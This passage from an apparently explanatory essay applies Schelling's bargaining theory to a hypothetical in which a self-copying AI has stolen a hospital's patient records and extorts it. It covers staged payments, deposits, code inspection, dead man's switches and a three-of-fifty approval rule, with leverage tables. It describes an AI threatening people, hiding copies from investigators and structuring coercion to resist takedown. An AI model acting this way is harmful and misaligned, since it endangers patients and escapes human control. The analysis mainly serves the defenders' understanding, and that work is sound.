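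Schelling suggests dividing a bargain into small steps when neither side trusts the other. In his example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat. If they take turns making small contributions, either can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one contribution.

The hospital could pay in stages for anything the AI can hand over and the managers can test. If the AI had locked them out of twenty systems, they could pay for each one as they regained control of it.

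A promise of silence is harder to divide into stages. The hospital could pay $80,000 a month for as long as the records stayed private, instead of buying a $4 million account at once. This would limit how much money it lost if a copy broke the deal, but a copy could still publish every patient's records after the first payment.

Monthly payments give the AI a continuing reason to keep its promise. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the arrangement ends for some unrelated reason, the AI can expect about twenty payments, worth $1.6 million. It would then turn down a criminal buyer who offered $1 million for the records, but not one who offered $2 million. A copy that received none of the hospital's money would accept either offer. The hospital would also have to keep paying with no set end date, because if the AI knew which payment was the last, it would have no reason to keep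 its promise after receiving it. But each payment would give the police another chance to trace the account's user.

### A hostage or a deposit

In Schelling's kidnapping example, the prisoner had to make his promise believable by telling the kidnapper a guilty secret that the kidnapper could use against him. Schelling adds that a prisoner without such a secret might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper.

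In the hospital's case, the AI is making the threat and its promise is the one in doubt, so it would have to give the managers something to use against it. The addresses of its servers would make a poor hostage. A hostage is useful only if the side holding it has a reason not to harm it, and the managers would give the addresses to the police within the hour. The AI would expect this and leave at least one server off the list.

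A deposit would work better in principle. The AI could place $1 million with a third party, who would give it to the hospital if the records appeared and return it to the AI if they did not. With fifty copies, the chance of harm after payment was 64 per cent, and the hospital could justify paying at most $3.6 million. A 64 per cent chance of receiving the deposit is worth $640,000 to the hospital, which raises the limit to about $4.2 million, enough to accept a demand for $4 million. Nobody would have to work out which copy had leaked the records, so the deposit would also cover leaks by copies that the hospital doesn't know about.

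However, an AI with $1 million to spare may not need to rob a hospital. It would also have to find someone to hold the money, and *Conditional Recall* warns that mediators may pursue their own interests. According to KrebsOnSecurity, investigators suspect that executives at two firms that negotiate with ransomware gangs had unusually close relations with ShinyHunters, and the FBI has arrested and charged one cybersecurity executive in the case. The courts have yet to test these allegations. A victim who relied on a go-between with such ties would need a promise from the go-between as well as from the AI.

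Lawful businesses make their promises believable through the courts. Schelling counts the "right" to be sued among a company's useful privileges, because without it nobody could safely lend to the company or sign a contract with it. A registered company run by AIs could have that privilege but could not use it to guarantee a ransom deal.

### What one copy's code can show

The AI might offer to let outside experts inspect its weights, instructions and memory. Programs that read each other's code can make binding deals, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that they can be transparent to one another in a way that people cannot. In the simulated prisoner's dilemmas of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, programs cooperated more often as they learned more about each other. But the same paper calls it a strong assumption that each side sees the other's exact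 program. More often, one side can only question the other, or knows only which family of models the other belongs to.

Inspection has weaknesses even when the experts understand everything they see. Someone can change the code afterwards, as *Conditional Recall* mentions. Other people can also influence a copy without touching its code. In simulated workplace chats, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone with no right to release them from it. A stranger might therefore get an inspected copy to drop its promise by telling it that the deal was off.

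The third weakness is specific to copying. If the experts prove that one of fifty copies will never publish the records, the chance that the promise fails drops only from 63.6 to 62.8 per cent, because any of the other forty-nine could still publish them. If the managers knew that all fifty had the same weights, instructions and memory, one good result would apply to all of them. But the AI chooses which copy to show, and it can give the others different instructions.

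Governments would have the same trouble checking treaties on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult because inspectors have to know every place where it runs. It suggests keeping the weights in a secure datacentre and monitoring that datacentre closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss large secret deployments. A hospital has far less power to search than a government, and the weights of its AI have already spread.

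Openness can also make an AI's threats more believable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work showing that when agents can simulate each other, new threats become possible and everyone can end up worse off. Experts who confirmed that a copy would keep its promise might also confirm that it would carry out its threat.

### One copy in charge

The AI could try to solve the problem of fifty separate promises by letting only one copy hold the records. Only that copy could then break the deal after the hospital pays, but the hospital's helpers would also need to disable only that copy if the hospital refuses. Leverage falls to 8 percentage points, the same as if the other forty-nine copies did not exist, and the hospital should pay at most $800,000.

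States with nuclear weapons face a similar choice. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. Leaders want their weapons to work whenever they order it and never otherwise. If they keep control centralized, an enemy who cuts them off from their forces may prevent any response. If they let officers in the field use the weapons on their own authority, the forces can still respond, but an officer might act without orders.

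The AI could try to make both its threat and its promise believable with a dead man's switch, by telling the other copies to publish if the controlling copy goes silent. That would restore the threat. But a copy that can publish when the controller is silent can also publish while the controller is still sending orders, so the promise would again depend on the restraint of all fifty copies.

Narang argues that states move between these arrangements as a crisis develops. He believes Pakistan keeps central control in peacetime but would give field units the ability to use some weapons early in a conflict, before India could disrupt its communications. The AI might change its arrangements too. It could truthfully tell the managers on Thursday that only one copy had the records, then distribute them on Friday because the hospital's own search had made its servers begin to disappear.

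### When three copies must agree

Instead of giving one copy central control or letting every copy act alone, an AI could require several copies to approve an action. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, discusses a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive the signing key is convenient but lets any of them steal, while requiring all of them to sign every cheque is safe but slow. The usual solution is to require three signatures, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

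In the hospital example, some minimum number of the fifty copies would have to agree before any of them could do harm. The table below again assumes that each copy has a 90 per cent chance of being caught if the hospital refuses and a 2 per cent chance of wanting to break the promise if the hospital pays.

| Copies that must agree | Chance of harm if the hospital refuses | Chance of harm if it pays | Leverage (points) | Most it should pay |
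|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 63.6% | 35.9 | $3.6 million |
| 2 | 96.6% | 26.4% | 70.2 | $7.0 million |
| 3 | 88.8% | 7.8% | 81.0 | $8.1 million |
| 4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 73.2 | $7.3 million |
| 5 | 56.9% | 0.3% | 56.6 | $5.7 million |
| 10 | 2.5% | almost 0% | 2.5 | $0.2 million |

On average, five copies survive the search and only one wants to break the promise. Requiring three copies to act lets the AI carry out most of its threats but stops most breaches. The AI becomes about 11 percentage points less likely to carry out its threat and 56 points more likely to keep its promise. In principle, then, an AI can make both a credible threat and a credible promise. The gain depends on copies being more likely to survive than to cheat. If both chances were 10 per cent, leverage would be zero however many copies were required.

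The figure of 81 points also depends on several favourable assumptions. One is that the hospital has to find and disable each copy separately. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a single measure disables them all, leverage falls to 37 points. Another is that every surviving copy is willing to carry out the threat. If only half are willing, the chance that at least three can and will act falls from 89 to 46 per cent.

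The copies must also decide independently whether to keep the promise. When any copy could act alone, it helped the AI if the managers thought that *e*, each copy's chance of breaking the promise, was the same for every copy and equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent. Under the rule of three, the same uncertainty doubles the chance of a breach, from 8 to 16 per cent, because a copy that wants to break the promise is more likely to find two others that want to as well. Persuasion would raise the chance further. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one copy wants to break the deal, and if that copy could always persuade two others to help, the rule would not reduce the risk at all. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined within hours of one another's messages, although one agent's objection was enough to stop an email.

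The surviving copies have to communicate to agree on anything. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, caution that requiring several parties to cooperate does not by itself make a system more secure, and that the channels between them can give attackers another way in. Here the attacker is the hospital. If investigators block the channel, three surviving copies on three servers can do no more harm than none. The weak point of central control has therefore moved from one copy to the connection between copies.

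Finally, the promise depends on no copy being able to get around the rule, and the managers have less reason to accept this assumption than any of the others. A copy that only agrees to wait for two others can change its mind. The rule is secure only if no copy can do the harm alone, but the instance that stole the records had all of them. That instance would have to have deleted its complete set, which nobody can prove.

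From outside, an AI with such a rule looks the same as one that only claims to have it, and either has reason to make the claim. If the managers thought there was even a one in ten chance that the rule was real, leverage would rise from 36 to just over 40 points, enough to justify paying $4 million if they ignored later demands. But as with the claim to have hidden copies, hearing the claim should not change the managers' estimate of the chance that it is true.

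### What the managers can rely on

The hospital can take measures of its own without knowing how the copies are organised. Under the arrangement that gives the AI the most leverage, in which any three of fifty copies must agree, the promise is worth up to $8.1 million. If the hospital has an even chance of finding one measure that stops every copy, such as closing a shared account, the most it should pay falls to $3.7 million. If it instead changes its passwords, which removes the $6 million of damage from disruption, the limit is $3.2 million. Doing both lowers the limit to $1.5 million. The managers should therefore use Thursday evening to deal with shared accounts, keys and passwords before turning to negotiation.

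For anything the AI offers in return, the people deciding whether to pay can ask what they would notice if it cheated. If it lied about a password, they would find out by testing it. If a reliable third party held a deposit, they would receive the money after a leak. But if the AI kept a copy of the records after claiming to have deleted them, they would notice nothing until it used them, so they should estimate the risk after payment as though it had never offered to delete them.

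The hospital may also gain from being unable to make promises of its own. Schelling observes that a secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, which is a nuisance if he wants to sell his vote but protects him if he might face threats. Similarly, if an outside body had to approve all of the hospital's cloud accounts, the hospital could not promise an AI an account by Friday. An AI that knew this beforehand would have less to gain from threatening the hospital.
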